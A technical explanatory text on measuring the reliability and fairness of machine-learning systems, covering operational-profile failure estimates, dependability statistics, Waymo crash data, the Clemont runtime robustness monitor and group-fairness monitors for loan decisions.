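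This may explain why all three estimates in the table are below the test error, by a factor of nearly ten for the sparse points. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' robustness, but λ is by definition the chance of an error on the next input, so if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ. The gap is widest for the sparse points and narrowest for the dense ones, as one would expect if the unlabelled cells contained errors that the estimates don't count.

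The firm can use its logs to find which of these cells have started to receive inputs, and ask people to label some of those inputs. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) proposes a cycle of this kind, which combines automatic judgements of correctness with labels for a sample of operating inputs and then retrains the network.

The sampling in the third step treats every point within a cell as equally likely. Real variation, for example in lighting, may concentrate inputs in one corner of the cell. Engineers can use unlabelled logs to check the assumption for cells that receive many inputs, but most cells will receive few or none.

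The calculation assumes independence twice. The definition of λ treats successive inputs as independent, but consecutive frames of the same sign are not, so Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first appears. The variance formula treats the estimated weights and error rates as independent of one another. It may understate the uncertainty, because one recorded point raises the weights of many neighbouring cells. Dong and colleagues accept that this second assumption is hard to justify but keep it because it makes the mathematics manageable. Collecting logs cannot make the assumption true, though an assessor could repeatedly resample them to see how much the total varies.

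### Camera images and two vehicles

Even if the assessor only split each value's range in two, a 32-by-32 colour image would have 2^3072 cells. Dong and colleagues avoid this by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They estimate the operational profile from the compressed images. Around each reconstructed image they then draw a small region in the original pixel space, and they estimate its error rate with a sampling method designed for rare events. Since they can afford to test only k regions, they pick these at random and compute

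$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where w_i is the estimated weight of region i.

This formula appears to count frequency twice. Each recorded image has one region, so common kinds of image already supply more regions, and the formula then also gives each of those regions a larger weight. In the weather example, if the three kinds of image occupied equally large parts of the input space, the effective weights would be proportional to the squares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The estimate would fall from 1.3% to 0.3%, mostly because fog would get almost no weight.

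Results on standard image collections suggest that such choices strongly affect the estimated failure rate. For MNIST digits, Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 3.7% and Dong and colleagues 0.05%, although the network misclassified 2.35% of the test images in both cases. For CIFAR-10, their estimates were 23% and 32% respectively, while the test error was about 8.5%. The two groups chose the regions differently, and Zhao and colleagues tested only those with the highest weights. A developer could not tell from these figures whether to expect the digit classifier to fail on one image in 27 or one in 2,000.

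Dong and colleagues studied the underwater vehicle only in simulation. They modelled a small BlueROV2 robot in a virtual copy of their laboratory's wave tank, where it had to follow a route, inspect objects at a safe distance and dock. Its detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The training images came from a larger simulated pool, to keep the detector from memorising the tank. The autoencoder compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight.

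The ground vehicle was a physical Jackal robot that had to recognise five signs, including a stop sign and a one-way sign. For both vehicles, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. They measured detection by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects.

| Vehicle | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
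|---|---|---|
| Underwater, simulated | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Ground, physical | 0.988 | 0.801 |

Adversarial training reduced the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate despite the loss of precision. The ground vehicle lost far more precision, and its score for the one-way sign fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues take this as a warning that training for robustness can make a system less reliable.

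Neither vehicle study compared the estimated rate with errors counted on later missions. Dong and colleagues came closer to such a check with CORONET, a decision tree that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their estimate agreed with a direct count of errors on 100,000 random samples. But CORONET has only 11 inputs, so this agreement is weak evidence that estimates would be accurate for an image with 196,608 inputs.

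A misclassification rate is also different from a collision rate. Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to trace a misclassified object through route planning to the loss of a safe distance. The tree shows how often the detector can err while the vehicle still meets a given safety target. They suggest basing that target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but warn that records of their failure rates may be lacking.

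### Counting operation without failures

An assessor can avoid all these assumptions about cells by counting failures in use. If the failure rate is λ, the probability that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − λ)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 0.05:

$$\lambda_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 inputs without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000.

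Zhao's conditions are that the inputs are independent draws from one operational profile, the system stays fixed, and whoever judges the outputs recognises every failure. Suppose the firm collects 30,000 frames, but each group of ten shows the same sign and always receives the same label. The firm then has only 3,000 independent results, which support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. Someone must also label the frames.

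Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far such evidence can go. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They treated the failure rate as uncertain and described an observer's prior belief by two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a failures in b hours of earlier experience. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

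$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}.$$

For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system runs for another t hours without failure becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), where t₀ is the number of hours it has already run without failure. The system therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. Showing an even chance of lasting another billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

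Prior evidence can shorten the test, but only if it is already almost as strong as the conclusion. With a = 1, the system has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. If the target is a million hours and the developer can test for a thousand, b must be 999,000. The developer must therefore believe before the test that the system has an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours, and the test raises that figure by only about 0.1 per cent.

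Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could justify such strong beliefs. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, far too low for an aircraft. They were also cautious about mathematical proofs, which can contain mistakes and describe only a formal model of the product and its surroundings. Both cautions apply to robustness certificates.

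In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. They rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubts were then about the simulator and the program that judges the results.

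### Joining prior evidence to operating data

Zhao and colleagues intend their cell-based estimate to serve as prior evidence for this kind of calculation. With the same a and b, now counted in inputs instead of hours, the expected failure rate after new observations is

$$\frac{a + \text{failures observed}}{b + \text{inputs observed}}.$$

Suppose the delivery firm trusts its estimate of 1.3% as much as it would trust 13 errors in 1,000 labelled images. In winter it labels 5,000 images and finds 220 errors, or 4.4%. The combined estimate is 233/6,000, or 3.9%, which is still too low because the prior describes a milder season. If the firm had kept separate error rates for daylight, night and fog, it could have reweighted them using unlabelled winter images and reached 4.4%. If the fog had also become thicker, the firm would have needed the new labels to detect the effect on its error rate.

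The choice of b determines how quickly operating data can outweigh the earlier estimate. Given the disagreement over MNIST, a large b would be hard to defend for a cell-based estimate on images.

### Driverless miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the rate on US roads, which was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles, because the upper bound on their death rate after that distance is about 3 divided by 275 million, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

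Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, has published crash results for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly that distance. The company does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical comparison, so the results do not show whether those miles were free of deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

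Estimating the rate of a more frequent outcome takes fewer miles of driving. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

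The percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. The 95% upper limit for three events in 271.3 million miles is about 0.03 per million, roughly a seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles had fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

The comparison depends on the operational profile, which here is the share of miles driven in each city rather than the share of inputs in each cell. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, with a mileage-weighted average of 0.67 across the five cities. The human benchmark varies far more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Moving Waymo's cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles would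 shrink the overall reduction of 82% even if neither human nor automated driving got worse.

Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where in each city its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. The figures cover surface streets, not freeways, in cities that get little snow. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the crash counts come from reports that the federal regulator requires. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

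A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. Counting every scrape would have made the rate much higher and the comparison with human drivers unfair, because people rarely report scrapes to the police.

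### Software updates and new cities

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. The company pools them because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and it relies on a separate safety review before each release. The pooled figures measure how the service has performed so far, but they do not show whether the newest release is equally safe. On a strict view, the mileage count for that release starts again at zero.

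Suppose a release drives 20 million miles before another replaces it. Even if nobody died in those miles, the developer could only put an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles on the release's death rate, which is about 14 times the human rate. The same miles would be enough to measure injury crashes, since there would be about 75 at the benchmark rate and 13 at Waymo's past rate. A developer can therefore check how often each release has common kinds of crash, but no release will drive far enough to show on its own that it causes few deaths.

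Starting from zero is wasteful if an update changes little, so a developer might count each old mile as half a mile, which halves both a and b in the formula above. Waymo's record of about 183 injury crashes would become 91.5 in 136 million miles. If the new release had 30 injury crashes in its 20 million miles, the combined rate would be 0.78 per million, close to the old 0.67, even though the new release's own rate is 1.5, more than twice the old rate. The developer should therefore examine the new miles separately before combining them with the old ones.

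The right discount is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also warned that a faulty repair can do unlimited harm, so only a long run without failures can restore confidence after a change.

A new city adds inputs whose error rate nobody has measured. The old results still apply to the old streets if the software is the same, but they don't directly estimate the error rate on the new ones. That evidence builds up slowly. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

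In July 2026, Waymo announced plans for driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and began testing its software on a new vehicle with a specialist on board. In August, it opened its service to everyone in Houston and Dallas. None of these six cities is among the five in the crash data. If Waymo records the city, vehicle and software version for every mile, it can calculate how much evidence it has for each combination. At first, it will have almost none for the newest combinations.

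## Clemont: a monitor that compares each decision with all earlier ones

Clemont, a tool that Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, checks a system in use for almost identical inputs that received different outputs. Waymo can count crashes because they leave damage and a report, but a misread traffic sign or an unjustified loan refusal usually leaves a log entry that looks like any other. If two almost identical inputs received different outputs, though, anyone who has both entries can see the conflict without knowing the correct output.

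### Pairs, inputs and histories

The property Clemont checks is input-output robustness. Its basic form concerns a classifier D and just two inputs, x and x′:

$$d_X(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_Z\big(D(x),D(x')\big) \le \delta.$$

Here d_X is the distance between inputs, d_Z is the distance between outputs, and the user chooses the limits ε and δ. If the outputs are labels, d_Z can be 0 when two labels match and 1 when they don't. Setting δ = 0.5 then requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. For a system that sets interest rates, δ might be half a percentage point.

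The strictness of this condition depends on which pairs it has to cover. If it holds between one input x and every possible x′, the classifier is locally robust at x, which is what a certificate for x proves. If it holds for all pairs of possible inputs, the classifier is globally robust. Gupta and colleagues add a runtime version, which requires the condition only for pairs of inputs that both appear in the decision history. Runtime robustness is therefore a property of the history, not of the classifier, and the same classifier can produce no conflicts in one month and many in the next.

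The definition assumes that one fixed function produced every output, so the operator has to start a new history with each software version. A system that picks its answers partly at random, as language models often do, can give conflicting answers to the same input.

### What a conflict refutes

Gupta and colleagues prove that every history of a globally robust classifier is robust, because a condition that holds for all possible pairs also holds for the pairs that arrived. A single conflict in the record therefore proves that the classifier is not globally robust. Later decisions can't change this, because the conflicting pair stays in the record.

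A clean history, however, does not prove global robustness. If a classifier D has a clean history and two inputs within ε of each other have not yet arrived, a second classifier D′ could give those two inputs different outputs and match D everywhere else. D′ would have produced the same history, but it is not globally robust. Analyzing the record cannot distinguish D from D′ while some such pair remains unseen, and with real-valued inputs some pair always does, however long the record is.

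Izza and Marques-Silva's argument about switching points already rules out global robustness for an ordinary classifier, so refuting it with a conflict adds little new information. The classifier of Leino and colleagues is an exception, provided the user counts "abstain" as compatible with every label. A conflict does show that robustness fails among real inputs. It also limits the certificates that are possible for those inputs. If two images 0.10 apart received different labels, no sound certificate for either of them can have a radius of 0.10 or more.

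### Five loan applications

Suppose a lender's model sees only an applicant's yearly income and existing debt. The lender considers two applications similar if neither amount differs by more than $5,000. For each new decision, Clemont returns a witness set, which contains every earlier decision with a similar input and a different output:

$$M = \big\{(x_i,z_i) : i \le n,\; d_X(x_{n+1},x_i) \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ d_Z(z_{n+1},z_i) > \delta\big\}.$$

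An empty set means no alarm. The table follows five applications in order of arrival.

| Application | Income | Debt | Decision | Similar earlier applications | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $30,000 | Approve | None | None |
| 2 | $80,000 | $10,000 | Approve | None | None |
| 3 | $53,000 | $34,000 | Refuse | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | $57,000 | $34,000 | Approve | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | $51,000 | $32,000 | Refuse | 1 and 3 | 1 |

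Applications 1 and 3 are similar, differing by $3,000 in income and $4,000 in debt, but the model approved application 1 and refused application 3, so Clemont raises an alarm. Similarity is not transitive. Application 4 is similar to application 3 but not to application 1, because its income is $7,000 higher than application 1's. Application 5 is similar to both 1 and 3, but only application 1 is a witness, because the model refused both 3 and 5.

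Three of the five decisions raised an alarm, but the model may have made no mistake. All five decisions follow the rule that an application is approved if income exceeds debt by at least $20,000. Application 1 meets the limit exactly, and applications 3 and 5 miss it by $1,000. Any rule with a cut-off will produce conflicts once enough applicants fall on either side of it. A lender may accept these conflicts or send such applicants to a loan officer, but Clemont cannot determine which decision in a pair is wrong, or whether either is.

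Clemont also misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Suppose the lender's policy required a difference of only $10,000 and a programmer entered $20,000. The decisions on applications 3 and 5 would then both be wrong, but Clemont would not flag the pair, because two similar applicants received the same answer. If the model had refused all five applicants, Clemont would have raised no alarm.

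The number of alarms also depends on the order in which applications arrive. If they arrive in the order 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, the same three conflicting pairs produce only two alarms, one at application 1 (with two witnesses) and one at application 4. One mistaken refusal at the start of the year can trigger an alarm for each of 500 similar applicants whom the model later approves, while the same mistake in December, after those approvals, triggers only one. The share of decisions with an alarm is therefore a poor estimate of the share of decisions with a fault.

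### Searching a growing record

The example needed ten comparisons, one for each pair. A record of n decisions needs n(n − 1)/2, or about 200 million for 20,000 decisions. Computer scientists call the underlying task fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search, which means finding every stored point within a fixed distance of a new one. Gupta and colleagues put their problem in this form by treating two decisions with matching outputs as infinitely far apart, so the search finds only neighbours whose outputs differ.

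Brute force compares the new input with every stored one. With d numbers per input, the work for the n-th decision grows in proportion to d × n. Faster methods first arrange the stored inputs in an index. A k-d tree, for example, repeatedly splits the space in two so that a search can skip distant regions. If there are few neighbours, the work per search grows with d × n^(1−1/d), which improves on brute force by a factor of n^(1/d). That factor is about 2 for 48,800 people described by 15 features, but about 1.003 for 20,000 small colour images with 3,072 values each. For the images, the tree barely reduces the search work and still has to be built.

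A second method, SNN, gives each point a number such that points whose numbers differ by more than ε are also more than ε apart. It sorts the stored points by this number, discards those whose numbers differ from the new point's by more than ε, and checks the rest by brute force. SNN works for Euclidean distance but not for the largest-difference measure in the loan example.

Most such indexes suit a fixed collection and are slow to update, but a decision history grows with every decision. Clemont therefore keeps an indexed long-term memory and a short-term memory, which is a plain list of recent inputs. For each new input, it runs a fast search over the index and a brute-force search over the list. When the list reaches τ entries, Clemont moves them into the long-term memory, rebuilds the index and starts an empty list. The split loses no pairs, because every earlier input is in one of the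 two memories.

The average cost per decision, for an index that takes f to rebuild, g to search and h(i) for brute force over i recent entries, is

$$T(\tau) = \frac{f(n+\tau) + \tau\,g(n) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} h(i)}{\tau}.$$

Raising τ makes rebuilding less frequent but brute-force searches longer. Suppose rebuilding takes 10 seconds and each brute-force comparison takes a millionth of a second. Rebuilding then adds an average of 10/τ seconds per decision, and searching the list adds about τ/2 millionths of a second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at τ ≈ 4,500, where each adds about 2.2 milliseconds. As the record grows, rebuilding takes longer, so the best τ rises.

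Clemont's new method can add inputs one at a time. It divides every feature into intervals of width ε, which splits the input space into boxes, and records which boxes contain a past input. In the loan example, applications 1, 3 and 5 all fall into the box with incomes from $50,000 to $55,000 and debts from $30,000 to $35,000. Two applications in the same box are always similar, so Clemont doesn't need to calculate a distance when application 3 arrives. Application 4 falls into an adjacent box. Applications in adjacent boxes may or may not be similar, so Clemont has to calculate the distances, which are $4,000 to application 3 and $7,000 to application 1. For application 2, all the surrounding boxes are empty, so the search ends immediately.

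A box and its neighbours number nine when there are two features, but 3^15, or about 14 million, when there are 15, which is too many to look up individually. Clemont therefore stores the occupied boxes in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a yes-or-no function. Software for these diagrams can intersect the set of occupied boxes with the set of boxes next to a given one without listing the members of either set. In the worst case the diagrams still grow exponentially, and the method works only for the largest-difference measure.

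The same measure lets Clemont search in parallel, because two inputs are within ε exactly when they are within ε in every feature. One processor can look for applications with similar incomes and another for those with similar debts. For application 4, the income search finds only application 3, and the debt search finds applications 1 and 3. Clemont keeps the applications that both searches find, which here is only application 3.

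Gupta and colleagues compared speeds on long records by replaying 10.5 million entries from a physics dataset with made-up outputs, using 12 and then 24 features. Decision diagrams were fastest with few features and a large ε, and brute force and SNN performed reasonably well throughout. On images, the diagrams became the slowest method as the number of pixels grew. Parallel search helped a lot on images, but beyond some number of processors the overhead cancelled the gain.

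### Attacked images

The first set of experiments used image classifiers from *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a public collection of downloadable models ranked by how many images they still label correctly under a standard set of attacks. For each image dataset, Gupta and colleagues took the best and worst models in the ranking and gave both a stream of images that included deliberately altered ones. An attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs.

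The results appear under the heading "Violations (%)", but the entries for attacked images are 0.948, 0.196, 0.344, 0.316, 0.767 and 0.186. If these were percentages, even the worst model would have produced fewer than one conflict per hundred images. The RobustBench ranking makes it possible to check whether they are. An attack that succeeds on a correctly labelled image creates one conflict between the original and its altered copy, so the conflict rate should be close to the accuracy that the model loses under attack. The table uses the RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

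| Model | Printed rate | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worst | 0.948 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 94.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, best | 0.196 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, worst | 0.344 | 53.8% | 19.0% | 34.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, best | 0.316 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 32.6 points |

The match is within a point in every row, so the entries are fractions. The worst CIFAR-10 model had conflicts on 94.8% of images and the best on 19.6%. For ImageNet the rates were 76.7% and 18.6%. These rates must be shares of the altered images, not of the whole stream, because if half of the 20,000 CIFAR images were originals and half were copies, no more than about half of all images could complete a conflicting pair.

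Training against attacks thus reduced conflicts considerably on two of the three collections but did not eliminate them on any. On CIFAR-100 the two models have similar conflict rates, 34.4% and 31.6%, although under attack the worst model mislabels 81% of the images and the best 57%. This is partly because the worst model in that ranking had also been trained against attacks. The other reason is that it makes consistent errors. It mislabels 46% of the images before anyone alters them, and the standard attack leaves those images alone, so they produce no conflicts and lower the model's conflict rate.

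The experiment also makes detection easier than it would be in an actual attack. The stream contained each altered image together with its original, so Clemont could compare the two. An attacker who wants the delivery car to misread a stop sign has no reason to supply an unaltered photograph of it as well. Clemont would then detect the attack only if the car had earlier recorded an almost identical image of the same sign, within 8/255 at every one of 3,072 values, and labelled it differently. This may be rare with a moving camera. The 94.8% measures how fragile the model is, which a tester could have found without a monitor, and is weak evidence of how many attacks Clemont would detect in traffic.

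An alarm at such a small distance deserves to be taken seriously. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured how far each image in several standard datasets lies from the nearest image of another class. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy examples, the distances were larger than the radius within which attackers change images in the usual tests. Zhao and colleagues put the separation at three to seven times that radius. Two images within that radius of each other should therefore have the same correct label, so if the classifier labels them differently, at least one of its labels is wrong.

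### Corrupted images and a second model

Fog changes pixel values by much more than 8/255, so a monitor based on pixel distance will not pair a foggy photograph with a clear one. For such changes, Gupta and colleagues compare embeddings instead. A second network, DINOv2, turns each image into 384 numbers intended to capture its content. Two images count as similar if the Euclidean distance between their embeddings is at most 7.5 for the two small-image collections, or 12.5 for ImageNet. The monitored images had simulated damage such as frost, fog and loss of contrast, at several levels of severity.

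All the monitored models produced conflicts, but the rate usually fell as the damage became more severe, except with loss of contrast. Gupta and colleagues suspect that heavy damage pushes an image's embedding so far from the original's that the monitor no longer compares the two. A certifier running on the same images would probably show the opposite trend, abstaining more often as the damage worsened, since fog shortened the certified radius in the experiments of Sun, Mehra and colleagues.

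The two kinds of distance can also rank models in opposite ways. In the test with damaged CIFAR-100 images, the worst model was one trained specifically to resist small pixel changes. Croce and colleagues show the same effect with fog at the highest severity. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model labelled 74.4% of 1,000 foggy images correctly, while three models trained against pixel attacks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They note that such training does help on average across all kinds of damage. A report that a model "has few robustness violations" means little unless it names the distance used.

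The embedding also makes the monitor depend on a second network, which can be wrong. If DINOv2 placed a 30 sign and an 80 sign close together, the monitor would raise an alarm each time the classifier correctly gave them different labels. Gupta and colleagues are right that Clemont's answers are always correct in the sense that it finds every pair within the chosen distance. But somebody has to decide before the monitor starts whether those pairs should receive the same label.

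### Decisions about people

For decisions about people, input-output robustness is a form of individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. Gupta and colleagues replayed three public datasets of German credit records, US census records (Adult) and records on criminal defendants (COMPAS). They tested small networks from two earlier projects, one by Ruoss and colleagues and one by Khedr and Shoukry, each with an ordinary version and a version trained for fairness. Two people counted as similar if no feature differed by more than 0.16. The entries below are percentages, since a value of 55.4 cannot be a fraction between 0 and 1.

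| Dataset | People | Ruoss: ordinary | Ruoss: fair | Khedr: ordinary | Khedr: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult | 48,800 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 40.6% |

Fairness training reduced conflicts in every case that had any, but those left can still be more than people can review. Gupta and colleagues suggest sending alarms to human experts, which for the last model would mean reviewing about 2,500 of 6,200 decisions. Even the 2.5% flagged on the Adult data comes to about 1,200 decisions.

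The rates in different rows are not comparable, because a longer record contains more earlier decisions that could conflict with each new one. A rate of 2.5% after 48,800 decisions may reflect a more consistent model than 2.5% after 1,000. The number of features also affects the rate, since people described by a few coarse categories resemble one another more often.

A conflict is also weaker evidence of an error when the data are coarse. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets for examples with nearly identical features but different correct labels. Eight had none. In the other five, most of which had features reduced to yes or no, eliminating all such pairs would require removing between 3% and 32% of the examples. On data like these, a model can be right about both examples in a conflicting pair, and a model that gives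 them the same label must be wrong about one.

The choice of distance matters even more here than for images. With a limit of 0.16 and incomes scaled so that 0 to $200,000 becomes 0 to 1, two people whose incomes differ by $32,000 count as similar. If the dataset codes sex as 0 or 1 and the distance includes it, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical are 1.0 apart, so the monitor never compares them. Someone looking for sex discrimination has to leave sex out of the distance.

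### Distribution shift and silence

Gupta and colleagues describe runtime robustness as "immune to data distribution shifts". This is true because the property covers only inputs that have already arrived. If the sign classifier's record for July contains no conflicts, fog in November doesn't change that. The 75% verified robust accuracy measured on the test set was vulnerable to fog only because the firm used it to forecast. The July record becomes vulnerable in the same way once the firm uses it to forecast November.

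If the source of inputs does not change, a record without conflicts does support a modest forecast. Suppose 10,001 independent inputs arrive from one source, so that every order of arrival is equally likely. If the first 10,000 contain no conflicts and the last input causes one, the last input must be part of every conflict in the set. At most two inputs can be part of every conflict, and there are two only if the set contains a single conflicting pair. The chance that one of them comes last is therefore at most 2/10,001, or about 0.02%. The argument fails under a distribution shift, because the newest input is then no longer interchangeable with the others.

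Even without a shift, this limit covers only the next alarm, and rare conflicts can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the classifier gives different labels to two nearly identical kinds of image, for instance one worn stop sign in sunshine and under thin cloud, and each kind makes up one input in 10,000. Clemont needs to see both. With p = 1/10,000, the probability that a run of n = 10,000 decisions contains at least one of each is

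$$1 - 2(1-p)^n + (1-2p)^n \approx 1 - 0.736 + 0.135 = 0.40.$$

So a run of that length misses the fault about 60% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing both kinds requires about 37,000 decisions, or 3.7 million if each kind occurs once in a million inputs.

A lack of alarms can also mean that most inputs had nothing to be compared with. Gupta and colleagues expect that, with their decision-diagram method, all the boxes surrounding most new inputs will be empty. This is even more likely after a shift, as the first night-time images resemble nothing in a record of daytime driving. An operator could check whether an input had anything to be compared with by also logging its number of agreeing neighbours, meaning similar earlier inputs that received the same output. The lack of an alarm is some evidence of consistency around an input if it had two hundred agreeing neighbours, but not if it had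 none. Clemont's search leaves these neighbours out, so counting them would require changing the search or adding a second one.

Another remedy is to generate the missing neighbours. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor for a university admissions officer who has to decide quickly whether to trust an automated score. Immediately after each decision, the monitor searches hypothetical applicants similar to the actual one for unfair differences in how the system would treat them. It can therefore check even the first applicant of the year, which Clemont cannot do. But the monitor must be able to query the system with its own inputs, and some of the hypothetical applicants may be people who could not exist.

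Clemont raises an alarm but doesn't change the decision. A newer line of work studies shields, which are programs that intervene in decisions while a system is running. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) is part of that work and identifies only one earlier work that enforced fairness this way. It isn't obvious what a shield should do about conflicts between individuals. If it changed each new decision to match the earlier one it conflicted with, the lender's first mistaken refusal would be repeated for every similar applicant who came later.

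### Keeping up with the record

Clemont does not use the model's internals, so the model's size does not affect Clemont's speed. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with formal verification, which they say usually fails for networks with more than 1,000 neurons. This is a fair description for arbitrary trained networks, but not for networks designed for certification, such as LipNeXt, which certifies ImageNet photographs in a single run. Clemont is limited instead by the size of the inputs and the length of the record of earlier decisions.

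The table gives the average time per decision and the memory use for brute force. Gupta and colleagues describe it as the fastest method in every category, but their figures contain two small exceptions. A k-d tree on 16 processor threads took only 1.87 milliseconds per decision for attacked CIFAR-10 images, and a plain k-d tree was slightly faster than brute force on the German credit records.

| Record | Decisions | Numbers per input | Time per decision | Memory |
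|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,800 | 15 | 0.69 ms | 250 MB |
| CIFAR-10, damaged (embeddings) | 20,000 | 384 | 2.36 ms | 388 MB |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 20,000 | 3,072 | 3.71 ms | 2,191 MB |
| ImageNet, attacked | 10,000 | 150,500 | 260 ms | 64 GB |

These memory and time requirements are trivial for a lender but not for a camera. At ten images a second, the delivery car produces 10,000 images in under 17 minutes. By then, comparing each new image with the record would take more than twice the time available if the images were ImageNet size. The sign classifier's 32-by-32 images are much easier to handle. But if memory and time keep growing in proportion to the record, the 8 GB laptop that Gupta and colleagues used for the CIFAR tests would run out of memory after about two hours of driving. With more memory, brute-force search would fall behind the camera after about seven and a half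 hours.

Approximate search methods are faster but miss some conflicts or raise false alarms, and Gupta and colleagues regard them as an option where occasional mistakes are acceptable. Storing embeddings instead of pixels saves even more, but embeddings can only be compared with others from the same version of the embedding network. The firm could also delete old images, but the monitor could then no longer find conflicts with them. A lender faces the same choice with its applicants' financial details, which it must keep for as long as it wants to compare new applicants with old ones. A monitor that only estimates how often each group of applicants gets a loan can discard the applications and keep a few running totals.

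## Fairness monitors for loan and criminal-justice decisions

To compare how often two groups of applicants get a loan, a monitor needs only four running totals: the number of applicants and the number of approvals in each group. It needs about as much memory after ten million decisions as after ten because it compares approval rates, whereas Clemont compares pairs of applicants.

Such comparisons measure group fairness, which concerns averages over groups and not how two similar people fare. The usual measure is

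$$\text{gap} = P(\text{approved}\mid\text{group A}) - P(\text{approved}\mid\text{group B}).$$

Demographic parity requires the gap in approval rates between two groups to be close to zero. Disparate impact divides one group's approval rate by the other's, and equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. A gap in approval rates does not by itself establish discrimination, since the groups may also differ in income or debt.

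### From four totals to an interval

Suppose the lender has decided on 2,000 applications from each group and approved 1,240 from group A and 1,080 from group B. The rates are 62% and 54%, a gap of 8 points. If the model approves each group at a fixed underlying rate and the decisions are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in each measured rate. Allowing each group a 2.5% chance of a larger error keeps the chance for the pair at 5% or less:

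$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.025)}{2 \times 2000}} \approx 0.033.$$

Each rate may be off by 3.3 points, so the gap may be off by 6.6. At 95% confidence, the underlying gap is between about 1 and 15 points. The textbook interval based on a bell curve would be narrower, from about 5 to 11 points, but it is approximate, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of decisions.

The interval expresses uncertainty about the model's underlying rates. The observed 8-point gap needs no interval, because it is a fact about those 4,000 decisions, even if the model or the economy changed along the way. *Algorithmic Fairness* formalizes this for a sequence of coin tosses in which the coin may change after every toss. A monitor that keeps a running average always gives the exact share of heads so far, however the coin changes.

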